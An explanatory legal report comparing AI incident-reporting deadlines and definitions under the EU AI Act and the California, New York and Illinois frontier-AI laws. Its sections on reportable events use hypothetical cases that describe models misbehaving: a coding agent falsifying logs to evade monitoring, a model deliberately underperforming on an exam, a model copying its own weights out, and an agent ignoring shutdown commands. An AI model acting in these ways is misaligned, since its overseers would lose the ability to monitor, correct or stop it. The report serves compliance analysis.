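# Overlapping deadlines for reporting AI incidents in the EU, California, New York and Illinois, and when compliance with a federal rule counts instead

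## The laws, the companies they bind and the agencies they name

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority that an AI system has caused serious harm, or has behaved in a way that suggests it could. The European Union has required companies that build the most capable models to file such reports since August 2025, and California has since January 2026. New York and Illinois will follow on January 1, 2027. Congress has passed no federal equivalent, so a developer may have to report the same incident to four governments, on different forms and by different deadlines.

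Each duty contains a "notification clock", this report's term for a legal deadline for telling an authority about an event. A clock has five parts: the event that triggers it, the moment from which time runs, the length, the recipient and the contents of the report. In California's law, the event is a "critical safety incident", which the law defines by four categories of harm or dangerous behavior. The developer has 15 days from the day it discovers the incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. Duties that differ in any of the five parts are separate clocks. New York and Illinois both set 72 hours, for example, but a report filed with New York does not meet the Illinois deadline.

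Federal law could remove or replace a state reporting deadline in two ways. The first is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. If Congress preempts a state's reporting duty, the duty stops applying, and the company does not have to declare or file anything in its place. The second is deemed compliance, which treats a company as having met one law because it meets another. All three state laws allow this for incident reports, but only after a state agency makes a designation, a formal decision that a particular federal law, regulation or guidance document may substitute for the state duty.

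### The four regimes in order of date

Article 55 of the EU AI Act contains the oldest of these duties. It binds providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. According to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, and "as appropriate" to national authorities. The duty began on August 2, 2025. For models already on the market before then, providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended text.

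For the first year, the AI Office could not punish anyone. Its powers to investigate and fine began on August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and keeps formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Those powers include demanding access to a model and having it withdrawn from the market. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can also order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings.

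Most of the large developers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories and Meta among those that declined. A company that declines must still comply with Article 55 and show that it does so by some other adequate means.

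Article 73 of the AI Act contains a separate incident duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the European Union published in July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) both report these dates. The postponement seems to affect Article 73 indirectly. The amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* delays the sections of the Act that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements, while Article 73 is in a later chapter. But until the classification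 rules apply, there are hardly any systems for Article 73 to cover. The amendment did not change the date for Article 55. While it was still a proposal, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

California was next. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Reports go to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The law's reporting terms appear to have stayed the same through at least the first half of 2026, since METR's comparison of the four regimes, updated on July 28, still gives the original 15-day period. The statute, which AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology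 to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", though changing them would take a new law.

New York's RAISE Act was rewritten after it was first signed, so older summaries of it are unreliable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version on December 19, 2025, after negotiating a rewrite with legislators, and signed the rewrite on March 27, 2026. The law firm Wiley traces this sequence in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and notes that the rewrite adopted the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law. The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the earlier article and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services (the DFS office), the state's regulator of banks and insurers. That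 office can write regulations and may consider adding reporting requirements, so the New York duty could grow without another vote by the legislature.

Illinois followed when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first of the state laws to require independent audits. The requirements for those audits, and for the published safety framework that they check, take effect on January 1, 2028. Incident reporting starts with the rest of the Act on January 1, 2027, because the enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no later date for it. Reports go to two recipients: the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the state's Attorney General.

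| Law | Duty begins | Report goes to | Enforcer | Maximum fine for a missed report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2, 2025 | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | European Commission, through the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Cal OES | California Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
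| RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | DFS office | New York Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | Illinois Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The EU's AI Office and the Illinois Attorney General both receive reports and can bring cases themselves. In California and New York, the report goes first to an agency that cannot itself fine a company for reporting late. California's Cal OES may pass reports on to other state agencies, and the DFS office in New York must consider sending them to that state's Attorney General.

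### The computing thresholds and the revenue line

All four regimes identify powerful models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Training compute is a crude proxy for capability, but a developer can estimate it before training starts. The EU threshold is 10^25 operations, and the three states use 10^26. A company whose biggest model took 5 × 10^25 operations would normally have to report incidents under EU law but not under the state laws.

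The EU's computing threshold creates a presumption that a model is covered, but the AI Office can exempt a model above it or designate one below it, as METR explains. The states' threshold applies automatically, and no agency can waive it. It includes computing used later for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it after release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU regime covers more models, risks and harms than any current state law.

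The state laws place the reporting duty on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. An incident in the middle of a training run can therefore count. California and New York make this fairly clear by including computing power that the developer "intends to use". Illinois omits those words and refers to a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. This probably has the same effect, but a lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover an incident that happened before the run reached the threshold.

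EU law instead binds the "provider" of a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*, a provider may develop a model itself or have someone else develop it, but must place it on the market under its own name. If a retailer commissions a very large model from a laboratory and sells it under the retailer's brand, the retailer could have to file the EU report while the laboratory files the state ones. Companies that only rent out computing power have no duties under the California and New York laws, which, as CSIS notes, bind only model developers.

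A frontier developer, which by definition meets the computing threshold, is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a rich parent company from avoiding the extra duties by using a subsidiary with no sales. Large developers must publish a safety framework, provide regular summaries of the risks from internal use of models (a separate duty from incident reporting) and, in Illinois, undergo the audits.

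### Smaller developers have the duty but no listed fine

All three state laws require frontier developers to report incidents regardless of revenue. The reporting clause in each law begins with "a frontier developer", while the clause on safety frameworks begins with "a large frontier developer". The legislators did not explain the difference, but California's findings suggest a reason. They describe incident reports as a way for the government to respond if dangerous capabilities emerge in a frontier model, and a model's capabilities do not depend on its developer's sales. A start-up with billions in investment and almost no customers can train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Writing a short report after an incident is also far less work than maintaining a safety framework.

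California, New York and Illinois require all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but their acts set fines only for large developers that fail to do so. New York's act, for example, allows the Attorney General to seek a fine where "a large frontier developer" fails to report an incident. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that hides a critical safety incident has broken the law in all three states, but none of the three acts sets a fine for it. All three preserve remedies under existing law, so an attorney general might use a general business statute instead, but that approach is untested and a weaker threat than a fixed sum. This looks like a real gap for as long as companies of that kind exist. The EU has no such gap because its fines apply to providers of general-purpose models regardless of revenue.

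### Territorial reach

The EU reporting duty covers providers who place general-purpose models on the market in the Union, wherever they are established, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act. A San Francisco company with no European office is covered once it sells such a model in the EU.

New York is the only state to limit its whole law by territory. The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". The limit is based on the model's location, so harm in Texas can still be reportable in New York if New Yorkers can use the same model. The Act also exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI.

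SB 53 has no territorial clause. As written, its reporting duty covers frontier developers and incidents anywhere, although a court would presumably require some connection to California before upholding a fine. The Illinois act uses the phrase "in whole or in part in this State" for the disclosure statement that large developers must file before operating there, but omits it from the section on incident reports. The omission could be deliberate, which would make the Illinois reporting duty as broad as California's, or it could be a drafting error.

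These differences hardly matter for a chatbot available nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* expects frontier developers to operate in all three states and calls the result a de facto national standard. The differences matter more for a model that a company uses only internally. If a California laboratory trains such a model and uses it only in its California offices, SB 53 applies in full, but the RAISE Act does not apply unless the model also runs partly in New York. Article 55 may not apply either, since the EU definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

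## Which events must be reported in each jurisdiction

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so an event reportable in one is nearly always reportable in the other two. The EU applies a different test, based mainly on the resulting harm. Some events meet both tests, but others are reportable only in the EU or only in the states.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

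- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit it

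Only deception can be reportable when nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged.

### Access to model weights

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that a model uses to turn inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards, but the state laws make a theft of weights reportable only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

The injury condition probably applies to unauthorized access, modification and exfiltration alike, because all three share one object (the weights) and the condition comes after it. A lawyer might argue that it applies only to "exfiltration", the last item in the list, and that unauthorized access is reportable without any injury. But it would be strange if a developer had to report an intruder who looked at the weights but not one who took them, unless the theft caused injury.

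The laws set no time limit between the theft and the injury. If criminals steal a model in March and use it to hurt someone in October, the theft becomes a critical safety incident in October, and the developer may struggle to find out that this has happened.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter contains a second, broader definition, which counts weight thefts that lead only to property damage and applies to foundation models of any size. This definition determines which employees the whistleblower rules protect, and it doesn't widen the company's duty to report. It does make it harder to argue that legislators forgot about property damage when they wrote the reporting definition, although leftover wording from an earlier draft could also explain the mismatch.

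### Harm from a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
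- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The requirement that no human be supervising excludes many incidents. Suppose a criminal directs a model through each stage of a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion worth of data. The damage is large enough, and the laws count intangible property, but the attack isn't a catastrophic risk as the states define it because a human supervised it. It probably would be if the criminal had given the model a target and left it to act unsupervised.

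All three laws have the same exclusions. Harm does not count if it comes from information that people could already find in much the same form outside a foundation model. Lawful activity of the federal government does not count either. Harm that a model caused together with other software does not count if the model's contribution was immaterial. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

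The laws are less clear about disasters below the threshold, such as a case where a model helps someone make a nerve agent that kills 40 people. On the stricter reading, no catastrophic risk has "materialized", because the risk is defined as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A regulator could argue that the reporting category covers "harm" of any size, and that the risk materialized when a weapon that could have killed hundreds was released, even if fewer people died. The stricter reading fits the text better, but a developer would be unwise to rely on it in such a case.

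### Loss of control

Any bodily injury meets the harm threshold here, even if it isn't serious. An incident that causes a broken wrist can be reportable if the developer lost control of the model, while the 40 deaths in the nerve agent example may not be reportable if the model did what its user asked.

None of the three laws defines "loss of control". An agent that keeps running after its operators try to shut it down, and then disables equipment in a hospital, is a clear case. A chatbot that encourages a user to self-harm, against its developer's instructions, is much harder to classify, because it has malfunctioned but the developer can still change it or switch it off. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which suggests that the legislators meant a model that escapes control, not one that gives harmful answers.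 On that reading, most deaths linked to chatbots are not critical safety incidents.

### Deception of the developer

An event must meet several conditions to fall in the deception category. The model must deceive the developer, so lying to a customer is not enough, and it must do so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A coding agent that writes false log entries to hide its actions from monitoring software would meet both of these conditions. One that wrongly reports that its code passed a test probably would not, unless it did so to get around a safety check.

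The deception must also happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers run many tests that try to provoke deception, and without this exemption they would have to file a report whenever such a test succeeded. But the exemption covers only tests designed for that purpose. If a developer gives a model a biology exam to measure its knowledge, for example, the model might notice that it is being tested and fail on purpose. The glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, lists such deliberate underperformance as an example of deception. The state laws don't define "deceptive techniques", but the behavior would presumably qualify. The exemption would not apply, because the exam was designed to measure knowledge of biology.

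The last condition is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The laws do not give a baseline for the increase, so this condition leaves developers more discretion than any other part of the definition. A developer whose earlier risk assessment assumed that its models sometimes deceive their overseers could argue that one more example does not show increased risk. That argument would be harder to make for a developer that had called its models trustworthy, which gives developers a perverse incentive to describe deception as normal.

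### Differences between the three state texts

Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois act as modeled in significant part on the California and New York laws. New York and Illinois repeat California's four categories, its definition of catastrophic risk and its exclusions, changing only the numbering and format.

The three state laws differ in their surrounding text. California and Illinois encourage, but do not require, developers to report incidents with foundation models below the frontier threshold, while New York does not encourage such reports. Illinois also defines "deploy" slightly differently, leaving out sharing a model with a third party mainly for research. That should not affect incident reports, because catastrophic risks can also arise from developing, storing or using a model. The difference most likely to matter is New York's territorial limit, which can exclude a model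 that never runs in the state.

Comparison charts made before New York's rewrite can be badly wrong about these definitions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* identifies the superseded bills as S. 6953-B and A. 6453-B. A chart is out of date if it relies on either bill or gives New York different incident categories from California's.

### Serious incidents under EU law

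Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a serious incident occurs when an AI system malfunctions, or something else goes wrong with it, and this "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

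The Digital Omnibus left this definition unchanged. In Article 3, it amended only the entries on safety components and company sizes.

The EU's list is much broader than the states' categories. A single death is enough, even if nobody lost control of the model. A hiring tool that discriminates in breach of EU equality law could qualify without physically harming anyone. The wording is also looser. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the terms are undefined or vague, and that industry has criticized this. For example, it is hard to say whether a two-day power cut is "irreversible".

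The word "indirectly" means that a human decision between the model's output and the harm does not necessarily break the causal link. If a model gives a nurse the wrong dose and the nurse administers it, the model has indirectly led to the patient's injury. The state laws use "results in" and "causing", which a court might read more narrowly. The injury would not be reportable under the state laws anyway, because it would not involve stolen weights or a loss of control.

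Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act refers to AI systems, while Article 55 puts the reporting duty on providers of models. A model is usually one component of a system, and another company may have built the rest. The Code of Practice therefore makes the duty depend on whether the model's involvement led to the harm, directly or indirectly. Signatories need only "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that this link exists before they must report. Article 73, which covers high-risk systems, has a similar standard. There is little official guidance on general-purpose models. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 discusses the definition of a serious incident but expressly excludes incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk.

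The Code has the most detailed list of reportable events for those models. It repeats the outcomes in Article 3(49), specifies that harm to health can be mental as well as physical, and adds a "serious cybersecurity breach", which the Act does not mention. Such breaches include cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights, which the Code defines as an unauthorized person or the model itself accessing the weights or transferring them out of secure storage.

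### Six test cases

The table is for a developer that has signed the Code of Practice and sells the model in question in the EU and all three states.

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers steal a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, under the Code |
| A developer loses control of a model and one person dies | Yes | Yes |
| In ordinary internal use, a model falsifies logs to avoid monitoring and does no harm | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No, unless it is also a serious cybersecurity breach |
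| A model does the same in a test designed to elicit deception | No | No |
| An evaluation shows that a model could help to build a biological weapon, but nobody has used it to do so | No | No |
| A criminal directs a model through a cyberattack that does $2 billion in damage and injures nobody | No | Yes |

**Stolen weights.** The theft isn't reportable in any of the states, because nobody was hurt. Although intangible property counts, losing weights worth billions isn't a catastrophic risk that has materialized, because the model itself must do one of the three listed things, and here it was only stolen. The incident could be reportable if the model copied its own weights out of the company, because that would be evading its developer's control. If it also tricked the monitoring software, the deception category could apply.

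The EU result is less certain than it looks in the table. The Code lists exfiltration of weights as a reportable event, but its glossary provides that the AI Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict, and the Act's definition does not mention cybersecurity. A signatory could therefore argue that the Code only sets a timetable for breaches that also cause one of the harms in Article 3(49), so a theft that causes none of them is not a serious incident. It could also argue that the model's "involvement" did not lead to the theft. But the Code's definition of exfiltration covers theft by outsiders, so it is evidently meant to include ordinary hacking. The Code also lists breaches separately from deaths, property damage and the other harms, which would be odd if a breach counted only when it caused one of them. A signatory that wants to rely on the Code as proof of compliance should report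 the theft. For a company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, the duty depends on whether losing control of valuable weights is "serious harm to property", which the Act does not settle.

**A death after a developer loses control of a model** falls under both the states' loss-of-control category and the EU's first outcome. The EU would require a report even if the developer had kept control, provided the model's involvement led to the death.

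**Deception in internal use.** The state duty depends on how serious the deception was. If the false logs hid an attempt to switch off a safety system, the case for reporting is strong. The EU test depends on outcomes, and this event caused no harm, so it is at most a "near miss", which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near misses do not need their own report, but if a related serious incident happens later, the developer must include in its report any pattern of near misses that seems connected to it. The false logs would be reportable in the EU straight away if they were part of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the model trying to copy its own weights to an outside server.

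**Deception in a designed test** is exempt from reporting in the states and not reportable in the EU because it causes no harm. The state exemption covers only what happens within the test. If the model broke out of the test environment and deceived the engineers trying to contain it, the developer could no longer safely call that part of a test.

If an evaluation reveals a dangerous capability that poses a catastrophic risk, the three states require a report only if harm has resulted from that risk. Regulators may still learn of the result, because California requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. The New York and Illinois laws, which take effect on January 1, 2027, contain the same requirement. However, the summary is not due until the model is released, and developers can redact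 it to protect trade secrets or public safety.

**A cyberattack under human direction.** This attack falls outside the states' definition of catastrophic risk because the criminal supervised it. In the EU, it is a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. It is probably also serious harm to property under the Act, in which case even a company that had not signed the Code would have to report it.

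Whether an event must be reported sometimes depends on judgments that a developer must make quickly and with incomplete facts. The Commission has tried to make it easier to report doubtful cases. It published a reporting template for general-purpose models on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission does not consider a report an admission of wrongdoing, but that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

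### Which events all four regimes cover

All four regimes cover deaths and serious injuries that follow from a loss of control or from interference with model weights. They all also cover a catastrophic risk that fully materializes, because more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage would meet the EU's definition too.

Only the EU requires reports of model weight thefts and human-directed cyberattacks that injure nobody, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious environmental damage. It is also the only jurisdiction that requires a report of a death when the developer kept control of the model, the weights were secure, and the incident was not a catastrophe.

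No kind of event is reportable in only one state, except in cases that depend on where the model runs. But the three states together cover two kinds of event that the EU generally does not: minor injuries after a loss of control, because the EU requires serious harm to health, and deception by a model that has not yet hurt anyone. Reports of such deception are the only early warning the states get that a model is working against its developer. A company that used the EU definition worldwide because the EU law is the broadest would fail to report this deception.

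## When each deadline starts and how long it runs

An incident that must be reported in several places has several deadlines, which often start at different times. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, it starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. Under the EU's Code of Practice, it starts when the developer learns that its model played a part.

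| Duty | Time runs from | Length | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovering the incident | 15 days | Cal OES |
| New York | A determination that an incident has occurred, or learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has | 72 hours | DFS office |
| Illinois | Learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General |
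| All three states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovering that risk | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU Code: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2 days | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | Same | 5 days | Same |
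| EU Code: death | Same | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code: other serious harm | Same | 15 days | Same |

### Discovery in California

California's statute, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, requires a report within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident" but does not define discovery. Suppose engineers learn on day 0 that an AI agent has injured a warehouse worker, but take until day 8 to establish the loss of control that makes the injury reportable. The report is due on day 15 if discovering the injury is enough, or on day 23 if the developer must also know that the injury qualifies.

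The later date fits the wording better, because the developer must discover a "critical safety incident", not just an injury. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) likewise describes the California rule as covering only incidents that have definitely taken place. But a developer that dragged out its investigation to postpone the discovery would have a weak defense.

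Under the statute, time before the discovery does not count, so a developer that learns in June about an incident in January still has 15 days to report it. A bill analysis from September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), loosely gives the deadline in its synopsis as 15 days "of the incident".

### Reasonable belief in New York and Illinois

The Illinois act, as the General Assembly published it, gives developers 72 hours from "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. New York has the same trigger and a second one, a determination that an incident has occurred.

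Under the shared trigger, the clock starts when a company has facts that point to an incident, even if it hasn't yet concluded that one occurred. A company therefore can't gain time by declining to draw the obvious conclusion. In the warehouse example, if the logs show by day 2 that the agent is ignoring shutdown commands, the 72 hours would end on day 5, even if the engineers aren't certain until day 8.

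Neither act specifies whose knowledge counts. An on-call engineer might learn the facts on Saturday night, and the company's lawyers might not hear of them until Monday. Courts often treat what employees learn in their work as known to the employer, so it is safer for a developer to assume that the deadline runs from Saturday.

In Illinois, the report must reach both the emergency agency and the Attorney General within the same 72 hours. The agency must consult the Attorney General when it sets up the reporting mechanism, so the two offices may share a form, but the act does not require them to.

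### The 24-hour warning

All three states give a developer 24 hours to disclose a critical safety incident after discovering that it could imminently kill or seriously injure someone. The disclosure goes to an appropriate authority, which can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction.

This warning is an extra duty and does not replace the ordinary report. In Illinois the two have different recipients, so a call to the police does not count as a report to the Attorney General. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the Illinois window as shrinking from 72 hours to 24, which could wrongly suggest that one early report is enough. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also treated California's warning as separate, saying that developers who have alerted law enforcement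 still have 15 days to report to Cal OES. None of the three acts requires the authority that receives the warning to belong to the state that passed the act, so a single disclosure to the FBI might meet all three 24-hour duties, if the FBI is an appropriate authority for the incident.

The duty applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, which makes it narrower than it looks. The committee's example was a developer detecting that its model had helped develop a bioweapon. Under the definition that became law, this would usually not qualify until the weapon had harmed someone, and a warning is much less useful by then.

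### Whether a determination restarts New York's 72 hours

New York's 72-hour deadline starts when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The act does not specify which trigger applies when the two happen at different times. If a developer learns such facts at hour 0 and decides at hour 240 that an incident has occurred, its report could be due at hour 72 or at hour 312.

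On a lenient reading, the developer can choose which deadline to meet, because a duty to act "within A or within B" is normally met by doing either. A report within 72 hours of the determination would then be on time. Some early descriptions of the law fit this reading. The governor's press release, quoted in the New York Law Journal (2025), gives the deadline as 72 hours from "determining that an incident occurred", and the quoted passage does not mention belief. The comparison chart in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also lists only a determination, but it is weak evidence about the final text because it uses the superseded bill's numbers and thresholds.

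On a strict reading, whichever trigger comes first sets the deadline, and a later determination neither restarts nor extends it. The negotiations over the bill support this reading. Governor Hochul's proposal covered only definite incidents, according to City & State, and legislators negotiated to add reasonable belief. They would have gained very little if a developer could avoid that trigger by making its determination later. The sponsors' press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), also describes a duty to report "any time they reasonably believe" an incident has occurred. The lenient reading is also impractical, because nobody could tell at hour 73 whether the developer was late. A determination the following month would make its report timely.

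Under the strict reading, the determination trigger rarely matters, since a developer that determines an incident occurred will normally have had the supporting facts earlier. But the trigger could still matter if a cautious developer reaches that conclusion on thin evidence. It might also apply when someone else makes the determination, because the act does not specify who must make it.

The strict reading seems better. The DFS office could settle the question in its regulations. Until then, the lenient reading does little for a company that must also report in Illinois, where only the facts count. That company will have written a nearly identical report by hour 72, so it has little reason not to send New York a copy.

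### The EU's tiers and follow-up reports

Article 55 of the AI Act requires reports "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. Measure 9.3 of the Code of Practice, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets deadlines of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days for an initial report, "save in exceptional circumstances", a phrase it does not define. The 15-day deadline covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

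The tiers are outer limits. The Code commitment they implement is to report "without undue delay," so a developer with a complete report on day 3 should not hold it until day 10.

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, which can be well after it hears about the incident. If a power grid fails on Monday and the developer learns from the operator on Thursday that its model was running the controls, the two-day period ends on Saturday. The Code does not specify when the period starts if the developer only suspects that its model led to the harm. The sensible answer is that it starts when the suspicion becomes reasonable, because otherwise a suspected incident would have no deadline until someone confirmed it.

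When one incident has several outcomes, the shortest deadline applies to the initial report. A report on a cyberattack that kills someone is due in five days, not 10. If an outcome gets worse, the shorter deadline may already have passed. Suppose a person is seriously injured and dies 12 days after the developer learned of its model's involvement. The developer had 15 days to report the injury, but the 10-day limit for a death runs from the same starting point and expired two days earlier. The allowance for exceptional circumstances presumably covers this, provided the developer reports the death at once.

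After the initial report, the developer must file an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution. The Code defines an incident as resolved once the developer has adopted corrective measures to repair the harm where possible and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks. If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, the developer may include them in the reports on the first incident, as long as it meets the deadlines for that first incident.

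The state laws have no equivalent. A developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one but does not have to. New York could change this. The New York State Senate text of its act lists "post-critical safety incident information" among the extra reporting requirements that the DFS office may consider.

**Providers that have not signed.** The Code's tiers do not bind a provider that has declined to sign, such as Meta, but Article 55 still requires it to report "without undue delay". Depending on the circumstances, that could allow more or less time than the matching tier. The AI Office will probably still use the tiers to judge whether a report was late. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers. A non-signatory that took 20 days to report a death would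 need a good explanation for exceeding the Code's 10-day limit.

The Code is voluntary, so a signatory that misses a tier's deadline does not automatically breach the Act. But it could hardly cite the Code as proof that it reported in time. The law firm Latham & Watkins writes in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, which gives providers some leeway.

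### Which report is due first

Each deadline is its starting point plus its length. If S is the starting point and L the length, the first report is due at

min(S₁ + L₁, S₂ + L₂, S₃ + L₃, …)

counting only the duties that the event triggers. If all the clocks started together, the shortest period would always end first. They often don't.

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code learns on day 0 that its model was involved in a person's death. At first, the model appears to have only done what its user asked, which would not be reportable in the states. On day 9, the developer finds logs showing that it lost control of the model and that this caused the death.

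| Duty | Starts | Length | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, death | Day 0 | 10 days | Day 10 |
| New York | Day 9 | 3 days | Day 12 |
| Illinois | Day 9 | 3 days | Day 12 |
| California | Day 9 | 15 days | Day 24 |

Here the states' 72-hour period starts nine days after the EU's ten-day period, so it ends two days later. Because the states' period is seven days shorter, it ends after the EU's whenever it starts more than seven days later.

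This can also happen within a single state. If a developer has the facts for a reasonable belief at hour 0 and discovers an imminent risk to life at hour 60, its 72-hour report to Illinois is due at hour 72 and its 24-hour warning is due at hour 84.

Illinois's deadline is still likely to fall before California's, though. For California's to fall first, its 15 days would have to start more than 12 days before Illinois's 72 hours, and a developer can hardly discover an incident before it has the facts to reasonably believe one occurred.

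A team needs to record a separate starting point for each reporting duty and recalculate the deadlines whenever new facts arrive. Crowell & Moring advise companies to design their incident response around the strictest timeline, which they identify as the 24-hour one. That is good advice about how fast a team should be able to move, but a team that tracked only the shortest period would miss the EU deadline in the example above.

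### Weekends and holidays

The reporting provisions in the three state acts and the Code make no exception for weekends or holidays, but a general New York rule might give developers more time. Under the New York State Senate's *Public holiday, Saturday or Sunday in statutes*, a period "computed from a certain day" that ends on a weekend or public holiday extends to the next business day. If the period ends at a specified hour, it extends to the same hour on that business day.

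It is unclear whether this rule covers a 72-hour period. A developer that learns the relevant facts at 3 p.m. on Wednesday would ordinarily have until 3 p.m. on Saturday. If the rule applies, the developer has until 3 p.m. on Monday. The rule's reference to a specified hour supports the later deadline, but the rule refers to periods counted from "a certain day", and 72 hours run from a particular moment. The same reading would also move the deadline for a 24-hour warning from Saturday evening to Monday evening while someone's life was at risk, which the legislature is very unlikely to have wanted.

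Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Construction Law Section 20*, New York counts calendar days and excludes the day of the event. The rule applies to periods stated as a "number of days", so it probably does not turn a 72-hour deadline into three full days starting at midnight.

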